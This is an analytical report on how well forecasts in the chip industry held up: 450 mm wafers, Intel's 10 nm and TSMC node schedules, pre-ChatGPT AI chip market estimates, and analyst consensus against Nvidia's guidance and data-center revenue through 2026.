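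Engineering work on 450 mm wafers was advancing. G450C (2013), a briefing by the consortium that the chipmakers had set up in New York State, reported that suppliers were delivering more than 25 tools that year. Defects on test wafers had fallen from over 3,000 per wafer in 2010 to about 30, even though inspectors were by then looking for much smaller particles. Three months later ASML stopped work on 450 mm machines. In January 2014 the consortium's general manager still planned for volume manufacturing in 2018 or 2019, according to *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014). The consortium closed at the end of 2016, and by 2026 no company had put 450 mm wafers into production.

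One reason was that the savings would have gone to chipmakers, while toolmakers would have paid for much of the development. Hutcheson (2011), in *450-mm*, recalled his earlier best-case estimate that toolmakers would have to spend more than $100 billion if the change followed the pattern of 300 mm. Toolmakers had paid much of the cost of 300 mm and waited a long time to recover it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chipmakers have stopped beating the 450mm drums*, they now wanted chipmakers to take on more of the cost and risk. The gain was also smaller than advertised for some chipmakers. McLellan (2022), in *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?*, cites a cost model that put the saving at 20 to 25%. Lithography hardly benefits, because a scanner exposes a wafer one small field at a time and a larger wafer has more fields.

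TSMC also had a strategic reason. Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran its research and development, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that he saw larger wafers as a way for big companies to squeeze out small ones that couldn't fill such a fab. TSMC had gained from this at 300 mm, when its rivals were smaller. By 2013 its remaining rivals at the leading edge were Intel and Samsung, both bigger than TSMC. Chiang had about 6,000 research engineers and guessed that Intel had 8,000. If 450 mm tied up 3,000 engineers at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000 on everything else. He took this argument to Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and chief executive, in March 2013, and Chang eventually agreed. At a private meeting in San Francisco that July, Chiang told Intel's head of manufacturing, Bill Holt, that TSMC's priority was advanced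 technology.

Chiang told this story nine years later and had a part in it. He says that 450 mm ended with that meeting, but in 2014 Intel still said it was planned for the second half of the decade. McLellan's 2022 article quotes a different explanation, that Intel pulled its staff off the project in 2014 because its existing fabs were underused and it had an empty factory shell in Arizona. The two accounts are compatible, since Holt said in 2014 that Intel couldn't do 450 mm alone.

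450 mm wafers faced no known physical obstacle, although engineering work remained. IC Insights' *Companies Maximize 300mm, 200mm Wafers; Slow Progress on 450mm* (2015) listed both technological and financial hurdles. Forecasters needed to ask which companies had to pay and whether each would gain more than it spent. An analyst who had asked in 2010 whether 450 mm wafers could work would probably have answered yes and accepted the projected date.

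### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel controlled its own fabs and designed the chips it made, so it needed much less agreement from others. It also had a good record, having alternated since 2007 between a new manufacturing process and a new processor design on a schedule that Burt (2015), in *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*, compares to clockwork.

Early estimates put the first 10 nm chip in 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips*. In July 2015 chief executive Brian Krzanich delayed it to the second half of 2017 and added a third generation of 14 nm processors to fill the gap. Intel shipped a 10 nm chip in 2017, but in tiny numbers. SemiAccurate (2019), a website that had long been harsh on Intel, argued that this did not count as real production. In April 2018 Krzanich delayed volume production from the second half of that year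 to 2019. Laptops with Intel's 10 nm Ice Lake processors went on sale in 2019, so the last of these forecasts was right and the first was four years too early.

Krzanich blamed yield, the share of working chips on a wafer, which was improving more slowly than Intel had expected. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* explains that Intel had set a very high transistor density for the process, and without EUV it had to expose some features four, five or six times. Each extra exposure adds time and another chance of misalignment. TOP500 also suspected new materials in the contacts and wiring, but noted that Intel had not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell. The delay in EUV therefore contributed to Intel's delay, but it can't be the whole cause, because TSMC used the same older lithography for its first 7 nm chips.

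Even if Intel's 10 nm process had arrived on time, it would have disappointed anyone who expected a new node to bring faster chips. In Intel's 2017 figures, which SemiAccurate discusses, the first version of 10 nm was denser and used less power than 14 nm but was slower. Intel expected a version due in 2020 to be the first that was faster than 14 nm.

The delay cost Intel its lead in manufacturing. Its rival AMD was moving to TSMC's 7 nm process, and eTeknix's *Intel Stuck With Ageing 14nm For Another Year* judged in 2018 that AMD might be ahead early in 2019. In July 2020 Intel announced that its next process, 7 nm, would also be late. Its revenue still did not reflect manufacturing problems that had begun years earlier. Fortune (2020) reported that quarterly revenue had risen 20% to $19.7 billion, over $1 billion more than analysts had forecast.

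### TSMC's node dates

TSMC forecast that volume production of its 7 nm process would begin in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in the second half of 2022 and 2 nm in 2025. It met all four dates, though 3 nm production began only in the last days of December 2022 and 2 nm production in the last quarter of 2025.

These dates count as good forecasts partly because TSMC allowed itself more time. It started 7 nm and 5 nm production two years apart, then took about 32 months to reach 3 nm and nearly three years more to reach 2 nm. Someone who extended the two-year rhythm from 2020 would have expected 2 nm in spring 2024, about a year and a half too early, so TSMC's own guidance was clearly better.

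Chip supply is also still at an early stage when volume production starts. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), 2 nm chips made up 3% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. A supply forecast that switched to 2 nm chips on the announced date would have been at least half a year early.

TSMC was no better than others at forecasting dates that depended on other companies. Chang had presented a 450 mm schedule to investors before he dropped the project. In 2012, according to New Electronics, the president of TSMC Europe said that the company would have to use EUV after its 20 nm process and expected to have fixed the problems within two years. TSMC still kept its node dates because they did not depend on the EUV date. It introduced 16 nm, 10 nm and the first version of 7 nm without EUV, and adopted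 it once the machines worked.

### What separated the dates that held from those that slipped

The table gives the slip for each of the main forecasts, measured against the event the forecaster named, so a machine and the chips made with it have different outcomes.

| Forecast | Made | Promised | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography in volume production (roadmap) | mid-1990s | 2005 | 2019 (EUV) | 14 years |
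| Production-ready EUV machines (ASML, Nikon, Canon) | mid-2000s | 2009 | 2013 | 4 years |
| EUV at 125 wafers an hour (ASML) | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 2 years |
| 450 mm production (roadmap) | 2009 | 2014–16 | none by 2026 | 10 years or more |
| 450 mm production (consortium) | 2014 | 2018–19 | none by 2026 | 7 years or more |
| Intel 10 nm chips (early estimate) | before 2015 | 2015 | 2019 in volume | 4 years |
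| Intel 10 nm chips | July 2015 | late 2017 | 2019 in volume | about 2 years |
| Intel 10 nm in volume | April 2018 | 2019 | 2019 | none |
| TSMC 2 nm in volume | about 2022 | 2025 | late 2025 | none |

Forecasts made closer to the date had smaller errors, but lead time explains only part of the record. Suppliers of EUV light sources missed targets six months away, while TSMC hit a date about three years out. The light source needed a more than twentyfold increase in power, using methods no factory had used before. TSMC mostly avoided such steps. Chiang says that Intel was always the first to adopt a major innovation, such as a new transistor shape, and that TSMC waited a generation before following. Intel's 10 nm process combined a steep rise in density with other changes, and when several things are new at once, engineers can't easily tell which one is lowering the yield.

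Chipmakers shared costs on both EUV and 450 mm, but EUV needed fewer companies to agree. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to invest about $6 billion in ASML in exchange for shares and faster work on EUV. According to Fudzilla, $770 million of Intel's investment was for 450 mm development, and chipmakers and suppliers in the G450C consortium shared the cost and risk of testing the new tools. A single company could build the EUV machine with its suppliers, and every chipmaker at the leading edge wanted it. For 450 mm, all the makers of etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools had to switch together, so any large company that held back could stop the rest. Even with the investment, EUV arrived late, with the first products coming seven years after the 2012 agreements.

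A company that owns its process can also meet a deadline by lowering its target, which an industry waiting for a 250-watt light source cannot do. Chiang says that the dimensions of TSMC's 10 nm process were closer to those of Intel's 14 nm process. If so, part of Intel's delay came from aiming for a harder target.

TSMC's record of punctuality is weaker evidence that it will meet its next date than it looks. In 2013 Intel had a similar record, and a forecaster who relied on it would have accepted Intel's date for 10 nm, which the company missed. The warning signs were in Intel's plan, which called for a very large increase in density with lithography that was already at its limits.

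## Forecasts of AI demand for GPUs before ChatGPT

Node dates and wafer sizes limit what factories can make, but customers' orders determine how many AI chips they do make. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) on two Nvidia gaming GPUs and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The large internet companies then began moving their neural-network work from ordinary processors to GPUs. Nvidia, consultants and market-research firms soon published forecasts of how large this business would become. Most of their forecasts for 2025 were far too low. Their forecasts for the years up to 2022 were closer, and a few of those were too high.

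### Nvidia's data-center revenue

Nvidia sold most of the AI accelerators in this period, so its data-center revenue is the best single record of demand. That revenue also includes chips for scientific supercomputers and, from April 2020, networking equipment from Mellanox, which Nvidia bought that month.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Data-center revenue | Growth | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
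|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.34 billion | – | 7% |
| 2017 | $0.83 billion | 145% | 12% |
| 2018 | $1.93 billion | 133% | 20% |
| 2019 | $2.93 billion | 52% | 25% |
| 2020 | $2.98 billion | 2% | 27% |
| 2021 | $6.70 billion | 124% | 40% |
| 2022 | $10.61 billion | 58% | 39% |
| 2023 | $15.01 billion | 41% | 56% |

Growth was fast but very uneven. A forecast that extended the latest growth rate would have been too high in five of the six years from fiscal 2018 to 2023, and less than half of actual revenue in the other, fiscal 2021. People who followed the company closely also had trouble forecasting its growth. In spring 2018 The Next Platform, a trade publication about large computers, saw no reason why data-center revenue couldn't double to $4 billion in fiscal 2019. Actual revenue was $2.9 billion.

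### Nvidia's estimates of its market

Nvidia presented estimates of its total addressable market in data centers at its investor events. The Next Platform recorded estimates of $5 billion in 2015, $30 billion in 2017 and $50 billion in 2018. The estimates rose partly because they were for later years. The $30 billion was for 2020, according to Benzinga's *Here's What You Missed From Nvidia's Analyst Day*, and the $50 billion was for 2023. Tayal (2018), in *Data Center*, breaks the $50 billion into $20 billion from internet companies, $20 billion from cloud computing and other industries, and $10 billion from scientific supercomputing.

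In March 2019 Nvidia kept the $50 billion estimate for 2023 but added that the same market was already worth $37 billion in 2018. The Next Platform's *The Still Expanding Market For GPU Compute* explains that these figures counted servers. Nvidia's own data-center revenue in roughly the same year was $2.9 billion, so most of the $37 billion must have gone to servers without its chips or to other parts of the machines. The estimate implied growth of only 6% a year over five years, so it mainly measured existing spending that Nvidia hoped to win.

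Nvidia's estimate for 2023 covered the whole market, but its own data-center revenue in fiscal 2024 (roughly calendar 2023) was $47.5 billion, or 95% of that estimate. In the quarter that ended in April 2023, its data-center sales were still running at about $17 billion a year. Most of the revenue above that rate came from orders that followed ChatGPT.

*NVIDIA's AI-Driven Data Center Business Could Grow by 18 Times*, a 2018 article on the investing site The Motley Fool, gave a five-year horizon for that growth. The multiple matches a $50 billion market divided by Nvidia's sales rate at the time of $2.8 billion a year, so reaching it would have required Nvidia to win the entire market. The actual multiple was 17. Skeptics had the better argument at the time. Abhinav Davuluri of the research firm Morningstar told Business Insider in March 2019 that Nvidia tended to publish "pretty gaudy targets"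 and faced decent competition in data centers.

### Forecasts by research firms and consultants

Market-research firms usually counted chips, which makes their forecasts easier to check. Tractica, which later became part of the research firm Omdia, forecast sales of chips for deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. In July 2017, Tractica's *Deep Learning Chipsets* (2017) forecast that the market would grow from $513 million in 2016 to $12.2 billion in 2025. Thirteen months later, the firm forecast $66.3 billion for 2025, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Deep Learning Chipset Market to Reach $66.3 Billion by 2025* (2018).

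Tractica raised its forecast fivefold in about a year. On a logarithmic scale, slightly less than half of the increase came from a higher starting point, because Tractica now put 2017 sales at $1.6 billion, while the earlier forecast implied about $0.7 billion. The rest came from raising the annual growth rate from 42% to 59%. Tractica may also have widened its definition.

By 2019 Tractica's forecast was $72.6 billion from 2.9 billion chips, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* (2019). That is about $25 per chip, roughly a thousandth of the price of an H100. Tractica expected most of the units to be small accelerators inside phones and similar devices, so its revenue forecast can't be converted into a forecast of data-center compute.

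The consultancy McKinsey published the most detailed forecast, *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (Batra, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018). It estimated sales of AI-related chips, counting processors, memory and storage, at $17 billion in 2017, $32 billion in 2020 and $65 billion in 2025. Its 2025 ranges for AI processors alone add up to $18–21 billion, with $13–15 billion from data centers and the rest from "edge" devices such as cameras, phones and cars.

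In its predictions for 2018, Deloitte forecast that customers would buy more than half a million GPUs for machine learning that year, up from between 100,000 and 200,000 in 2016. It also cited an analyst's forecast that the market for machine-learning accelerators would be worth between $4.5 billion and $9.1 billion in 2022.

The 2025 sales figures most comparable to McKinsey's forecast come from the research firm Gartner. Gartner (2026) estimated that sales of AI processors exceeded $200 billion and that all AI chips made up nearly a third of the industry's $793 billion in sales, or about $260 billion. This wider category includes processors, high-bandwidth memory and networking, whereas McKinsey's included ordinary memory and storage but not networking.

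| Made | Forecast | Target year | Amount | Closest outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Nvidia, data-center market | 2020 | $30 billion | $6.7 billion (Nvidia's sales only) | 0.2 or more |
| July 2017 | Tractica, deep-learning chips | 2025 | $12.2 billion | over $200 billion | over 16 |
| About the end of 2017 | Analyst cited by Deloitte, machine-learning accelerators | 2022 | $4.5–9.1 billion | about $11 billion (Nvidia's data-center sales without networking) | 1.2 to 2.5 |
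| Spring 2018 | Nvidia, data-center market | 2023 | $50 billion | $47.5 billion (Nvidia's sales only) | 0.95 or more |
| Spring 2018 | The Next Platform, Nvidia's data-center revenue | fiscal 2019 | $4 billion | $2.9 billion | 0.73 |
| August 2018 | Tractica, deep-learning chips | 2025 | $66.3 billion | over $200 billion | over 3 |
| December 2018 | Batra and colleagues, AI processors | 2025 | $18–21 billion | over $200 billion | about 10 |
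| December 2018 | Batra and colleagues, all AI chips | 2025 | $65 billion | about $260 billion | about 4 |
| 2019 | Tractica, deep-learning chips | 2025 | $72.6 billion | over $200 billion | over 2.7 |

McKinsey's forecast looks much more accurate for 2022 than for 2025. Steady growth between its 2020 and 2025 figures would give about $42 billion for 2022. Gartner (2023) expected AI chip sales to rise 20.9% to $53.4 billion in 2023, which implies about $44 billion in 2022. This suggests that McKinsey's forecast was still roughly accurate four years after it was made, and that nearly all of the error arose in the last three years.

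McKinsey's forecast was probably less accurate than its match with Gartner's 2022 figure suggests, because Gartner seems to have undercounted the market. In May 2024 Gartner (2024) expected sales of AI accelerators for servers to total $21 billion that year, although Nvidia had just reported data-center revenue of $22.6 billion for a single quarter. Gartner may have counted only the value of the chips, while Nvidia sold finished boards and systems. If Gartner's 2022 figure was too low for the same reason, McKinsey's forecast was already too low by then.

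### Cryptocurrency buying and the guidance cut of January 2019

Anyone estimating AI demand from Nvidia's results in 2017 and 2018 also had to account for purchases by cryptocurrency miners. Miners earn digital coins by doing large numbers of calculations, and GPUs are good at the calculations for Ether, whose price rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. These miners bought the graphics cards that Nvidia designed for video games.

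Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for miners, partly to keep gaming cards available for gamers. In its reports for the quarters ending in July and October 2017, it said that mining was a significant part of sales in the category that included these processors. It said nothing similar about gaming, its largest business, where revenue grew 52% and 25% from a year earlier. Analysts routinely asked senior managers how much of that growth came from miners.

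The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) found that Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported what they believed were significant increases in demand from cryptocurrency miners. Other employees had made estimates that pointed to mining as a significant factor in gaming growth. Nvidia could not track which cards went to miners, so it had only estimates, but the SEC found that leaving them out while discussing mining elsewhere gave a misleading impression. Nvidia first named mining as a factor in gaming growth in its annual report of February 2018. It paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

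Nvidia itself forecast this demand poorly. It expected to sell about $100 million of products for miners in the quarter that ended in July 2018, but sold $18 million. By November, shops and distributors had too many mid-range cards, and Huang said that the excess would be corrected (TechPowerUp, 2018). Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $3.18 billion and forecast $2.70 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the next quarter (Howse, 2018, *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results*).

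On 28 January 2019, NVIDIA (2019) cut that figure to $2.20 billion, which turned out to be right. The November guidance had an outcome ratio of 0.81, a very large miss for a forecast made ten weeks before the quarter ended. The company's shares lost 14% (Pressman, 2019).

Mining explains much of the expected fall in revenue from $3.18 billion to $2.70 billion, but not the further fall to $2.20 billion. Nvidia had already allowed for the excess cards in its November forecast, and it said in January that inventory was falling about as planned. It attributed the shortfall to weak demand for gaming cards in China, slow sales of its new high-end cards, and data-center customers who had become more cautious and put off deals in the last month of the quarter.

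The delayed data-center deals mattered most for forecasts of AI demand. Miners mostly bought gaming cards, so data-center revenue was a better, though imperfect, measure of AI demand than total revenue. The Next Platform reported in 2018 that miners had caused shortages and raised prices for AI and scientific buyers, so part of that year's data-center revenue may reflect higher prices. But the slowdown that followed was real and lasted most of 2019. Data-center revenue did not set a new record until the quarter ending in January 2020, when it rose 43% from a year earlier, according to Futurum Group's *Nvidia Breaks Revenue Records in Data Center as AI Demand Surges*.

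### The pandemic and AI's small share of sales

Swings in gaming sales during the pandemic hid the trend again. People stuck at home bought gaming cards, and sales fell once they went out again. In fiscal 2023 Nvidia's gaming revenue dropped 27% to $9.07 billion while data-center revenue rose 41%, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Revenue for Q4 2023 Hits $6.05B, Beating Estimates* (2023). The two changes nearly cancelled out, so total revenue stayed at $27.0 billion. Nvidia also took charges of more than $1 billion in mid-2022, mostly for excess inventory, and the headline numbers made the company look to investors as if it were in a slump.

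AI chips were also too small a part of the industry for most forecasters to concentrate on. By Gartner's figures, they made up about 7% of all chip sales in 2022. On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gartner (2022) cut its forecast of the industry's 2023 revenue from $623 billion to $596 billion because of weak consumer demand. This was still 12% higher than the actual revenue of $533 billion reported by Gartner (2024), largely because memory sales collapsed. An analyst who had foreseen that AI chip sales would double in 2023 and added this to the forecast would have made its error larger.

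### What the optimists saw and what they got wrong

Nvidia's managers cited evidence that turned out to be sound. At the 2018 investor day, they showed that the ten largest internet companies were spending more on capacity and that neural networks for images, speech and translation were becoming more complex. Downloads of Nvidia's software for training neural networks had tripled in a year. In November 2019, after four weak quarters, Huang predicted strong data-center growth from conversational AI and from inference, or running trained models (statement reprinted in TechPowerUp, 2019). Data-center revenue more than doubled in the next fiscal year, though part of the increase came from Mellanox, which had sold $1.3 billion of equipment in 2019.

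The Next Platform was the most optimistic about the long run. It wrote in 2018 that the market "could kiss" $100 billion by 2025, but stressed that this was not a prediction. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was more than $190 billion in fiscal 2026 (roughly calendar 2025), about twice that figure.

The investment firm Loup Ventures forecast in late 2017 that Nvidia's revenue would grow by more than 25% a year through 2023, and that gaming would shrink from 57% of sales to 41%. If the firm meant fiscal 2023, its revenue forecast was slightly too high, since revenue grew by about 23% a year from fiscal 2018. Gaming's share had fallen to 34% by then. If it meant calendar 2023, which included the ChatGPT orders, the forecast implied revenue of about $37 billion, far below the actual $61 billion.

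The optimists were less accurate about who would buy the chips. Nvidia expected half of its $10 billion supercomputing market in 2023 to come from exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second (one exaflop). According to Tayal, it assumed that all 500 of the world's fastest computers would be exascale, but in November 2023 only one was. Nvidia also expected supercomputers to reach 30 exaflops in total that year. The top 500 together had about 7, and smaller centers are unlikely to have made up the difference. Nvidia expected further growth from areas including health care, transport, self-driving cars and manufacturing, but internet and cloud companies placed most of the orders.

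Several forecasters expected much of the growth to come from outside the data center. ABI Research's *Moving AI Processing to the Edge Will Shake Up the Semiconductor Industry* (2019) forecast that sales of AI chips for edge devices would rise from $1.3 billion in 2018 to $23 billion in 2023. ABI thought this market would not necessarily favor Nvidia. McKinsey and Tractica both expected custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, to gain on GPUs. McKinsey thought the two would split data-center training about evenly by 2025, and Tractica thought custom chips would bring in more revenue than GPUs. GPUs still earned far more in 2025, although custom chips, which were cheaper, had a larger share of computing power than of revenue.

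McKinsey also expected the market for AI memory to grow slowly, from $6.4 billion in 2017 to $12 billion in 2025, partly because more efficient algorithms would need less memory. Micron estimated that the market for high-bandwidth memory alone was nearly three times that size. Developers did make their algorithms more efficient, but they used the gains to build larger models.

In 2018, McKinsey's examples of uses for AI were translation, face detection, route planning, pricing, financial risk and self-driving cars. The demand for computing in each case depends on how much translating, driving or other work customers need. OpenAI researchers showed that same year that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Forecasting chip demand from that trend would have required guessing how many companies would pay for such runs and how many people would use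 the results, and in 2018 there was little to base a guess on.

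## Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-center revenue since 2023

More than 20 financial analysts follow Nvidia, and data companies such as Visible Alpha, LSEG and FactSet combine their estimates into a consensus. Nvidia reports its actual data-center revenue about a month after each quarter ends, so anyone can score these forecasts more exactly than the market estimates of the 2010s.

Most short-range estimates are for Nvidia's total revenue. The data-center share of that revenue rose from 60% in the quarter that ended in April 2023 to 93% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so errors in these estimates are now almost entirely errors about sales of AI chips and the networking sold with them.

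### The guidance of May 2023

On 24 May 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of $11.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, the same as in the previous quarter. Nvidia then reported $13.5 billion, with data-center revenue rising from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion in three months.

Revenue was 1.23 times Nvidia's guidance and 1.89 times the analysts' consensus before that guidance. The consensus was this far off even though the quarter had been running for three weeks and ChatGPT had been public for nearly six months. Nvidia could see its orders and had bought much more supply for the second half of the year, while analysts had its earlier results and guidance, which did not reflect the new orders.

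### One quarter ahead

The table gives the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance range for each quarter since then, the consensus forecast shortly before the results and the revenue Nvidia reported, all in billions of dollars. Most of the consensus figures are from LSEG or Visible Alpha. The last column shows the percentage of the gap between guidance and reported revenue that adding 5% to the guidance would have covered. A figure above 100% means that this forecast was too high.

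| Quarter ended | Guidance | Consensus | Outcome | Outcome ÷ guidance | Outcome ÷ consensus | Gap covered by adding 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 22% |
| October 2023 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 38% |
| January 2024 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 48% |
| April 2024 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 59% |
| July 2024 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 69% |
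| October 2024 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 63% |
| January 2025 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 102% |
| April 2025 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 202% |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 129% |
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 90% |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 104% |
| April 2026 | 78.0 | – | about 81.5 | 1.04 | – | about 111% |
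| July 2026 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 87% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 108.9 | 115.8 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 69% |

Analysts' errors were largest at the start of this period. Firstpost's *Suffering from Success* (2024) reported that analysts' estimates missed Nvidia's sales by 12% on average over the five quarters to April 2024. This was the third-largest average miss among S&P 500 companies with quarterly revenue of at least $5 billion and at least 20 analysts. Nvidia's revenue exceeded its guidance by 13% on average over the same quarters, so the analysts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the company's own.

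In the same article, Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage Jones Trading expected Nvidia's results to exceed estimates by less as the company grew. He was right for about a year, but the gap widened again in 2026. Brian Colello of Morningstar, also quoted there, considered supply the most uncertain variable and added up to $4 billion to each quarter's revenue to estimate the next. His rule worked well for the following four quarters, when revenue rose by between $4 billion and $5 billion each quarter. From October 2025, every increase exceeded $10 billion, and by October 2026 the increase was nearly $20 billion.

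### How guidance shapes the consensus

Nvidia's guidance comes with a narrow range, usually plus or minus 2%. Actual revenue exceeded the top of that range in all fourteen quarters. If the range described Nvidia's real uncertainty, some results would have fallen inside or below it, so the guidance is better read as an amount Nvidia is almost sure to reach.

Analysts nevertheless put their estimates close to Nvidia's guidance. Every consensus in the table is between 0.7% and 2.9% above it. For the quarter ending in October 2026, analysts polled by LSEG expected $104.2 billion before Nvidia's guidance, according to a report on the trading site Webull. Nvidia guided to $108 billion, the consensus rose to $108.9 billion, and revenue was $115.8 billion. Similarly, in early 2024 analysts expected $22.5 billion for the April quarter, according to Daniel (2024), *Nvidia just crushed earnings again*.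 Nvidia guided to $24.0 billion, the consensus rose to $24.7 billion, and revenue was $26.0 billion.

Guidance also hides how much analysts disagree. In November 2024, before Nvidia gave guidance for the January quarter, analysts' estimates of that quarter's data-center revenue ranged from $29.2 billion to $40.1 billion, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2025). The average was $32.5 billion, and actual revenue was $35.6 billion. That range better reflects what outsiders knew than the few percent that separate their estimates after guidance.

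Analysts' forecasts stay close to Nvidia's guidance, which the company regularly exceeds, so the press reports a "beat" almost every quarter. Adding 5% to the guidance would have predicted most of these beats since the start of 2025. Over the seven quarters since then for which the table gives a consensus, this rule's average error was about 1%, compared with 3.4% for the consensus. The rule would have helped much less in 2023, when demand had surprised Nvidia too. It would have covered about a fifth of the gap between guidance and actual revenue in the July quarter and two fifths in the October quarter.

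The 5% figure benefits from hindsight, since it is close to the average for 2025 and 2026, but an analyst could have found a similar number earlier. Firstpost reported that the 13% average was more than double the average of the past decade, which puts the decade's average below 6.5%. A rule that needs no hindsight is to assume that revenue will exceed guidance by the same percentage as last quarter. Its average error over the same seven quarters was about 1.7%, half that of the consensus.

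The analysts could have forecast 5% higher, but an analyst who goes well above guidance and is wrong stands out more than one who is 3% too low along with many others. Many investors also adjust for these low forecasts, so the published consensus is probably lower than what the market expects. Anyone forecasting chip supply is better off using the guidance with a mark-up and giving the consensus little extra weight.

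For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion was again above the consensus, which Business Today put at around $125 billion. Applying the 5% rule to the guidance gives $136.5 billion. Because the quarter has fourteen weeks instead of the usual thirteen, the guidance implies growth from the October quarter of 12% in quarterly revenue but only about 4% in revenue per week.

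The October 2026 outcome of $115.8 billion is less certain than the others because it comes from a press release, and Nvidia has not yet filed its full quarterly report with the SEC. Nvidia usually files that report on the day it announces its results, according to CNA's *Nvidia likely to delay its quarterly financial report, Semafor reports*. CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* (2026) described an investigation into the company's internal controls. SEC staff were also examining possible accounting issues, according to a November account cited in IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026). The scope of that inquiry was unknown, and it had established no wrongdoing.

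### Quarters that export rules changed

Three of the quarters in the table were affected by American rules on selling AI chips to China, each in a different way.

In October 2023 the US government extended its export rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier ones. China had provided 20 to 25% of data-center revenue, and those sales fell significantly in the quarter that ended in January 2024, as Visible Alpha's *Data Centers, Gaming, and AI* (2024) reported. Nvidia knew about the rules when it gave its guidance for that quarter, and customers elsewhere were waiting for chips. Total revenue still exceeded the guidance by 11%, so the rules affected where Nvidia sold its chips much more than how many it sold.

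In April 2025, with less than three weeks of the quarter left, the US government required a license for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's February guidance could not have allowed for this. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips. With those sales, revenue would have been about 8% above guidance, in line with 2024, but it was only 2.5% above, the smallest margin in the table. The 5% mark-up was therefore too high for that quarter, but it would have been too low without the new rule.

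The effect was largest in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Nvidia said that its guidance of $45 billion would have been about $8 billion higher without the export rule. Revenue grew only 6% from the previous quarter (NVIDIA, 2025), the slowest growth in the table. The ratio of outcome to guidance looks normal for that quarter because Nvidia had already subtracted the lost sales from its guidance, so the ratio does not reflect the rule's effect.

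The H20 rule also reduced supply more than the 2023 rule did. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

Nvidia now leaves data-center compute sales to China out of its guidance, as it did for the October 2026 quarter. Any such sales would add to the amount by which its revenue exceeds guidance. The US Commerce Department issued further export controls in November 2026, but NDTV Profit's *Momentum Is Real* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, still expected strong performance because demand was "far exceeding supply".

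### Error by horizon

Visible Alpha publishes consensus figures for data-center revenue alone and for years further out. The table lists several of them from shortest horizon to longest. Fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

| Forecast made | Period | Consensus | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, before the results | quarter ended April 2024 | $21.2 billion | $22.6 billion | 1.07 |
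| November 2024, before the results | quarter ended October 2024 | $29.0 billion | $30.8 billion | 1.06 |
| January 2024 | quarter ended October 2024 | $20.8 billion | $30.8 billion | 1.48 |
| November 2024 | fiscal 2025 | $110.5 billion | $115.2 billion | 1.04 |
| May 2024 | fiscal 2025 | $104.7 billion | $115.2 billion | 1.10 |
| February 2024 | fiscal 2025 | $96 billion | $115.2 billion | 1.20 |
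| November 2024 | fiscal 2026 | $170.8 billion | $193.7 billion | 1.13 |
| May 2024 | fiscal 2026 | $144 billion | $193.7 billion | 1.35 |
| 1 January 2024 | fiscal 2024 to 2027 | $364 billion | $628 billion by October 2026 | at least 1.7 |
| 1 January 2023 | fiscal 2024 to 2027 | $113 billion | $628 billion by October 2026 | at least 5.6 |

All of these forecasts were too low, and those made further ahead missed by much more. Estimates published just before the results were 6 or 7% too low, while those made about a year ahead were 13% to nearly 50% too low. The January 2024 forecast for the October quarter of that year missed by almost half because it came before three rounds of higher guidance.

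Analysts revised their long-range forecasts sharply after each Nvidia earnings report. Between 22 and 28 May 2024, after Nvidia reported quarterly data-center revenue about $1.5 billion above expectations, the consensus forecast for fiscal 2026 rose from $130 billion to $144 billion (S&P Global, 2024). That increase was nearly ten times the amount by which the quarter had beaten expectations, and it applied to a year that would not begin for eight months. The raised forecast was still too low.

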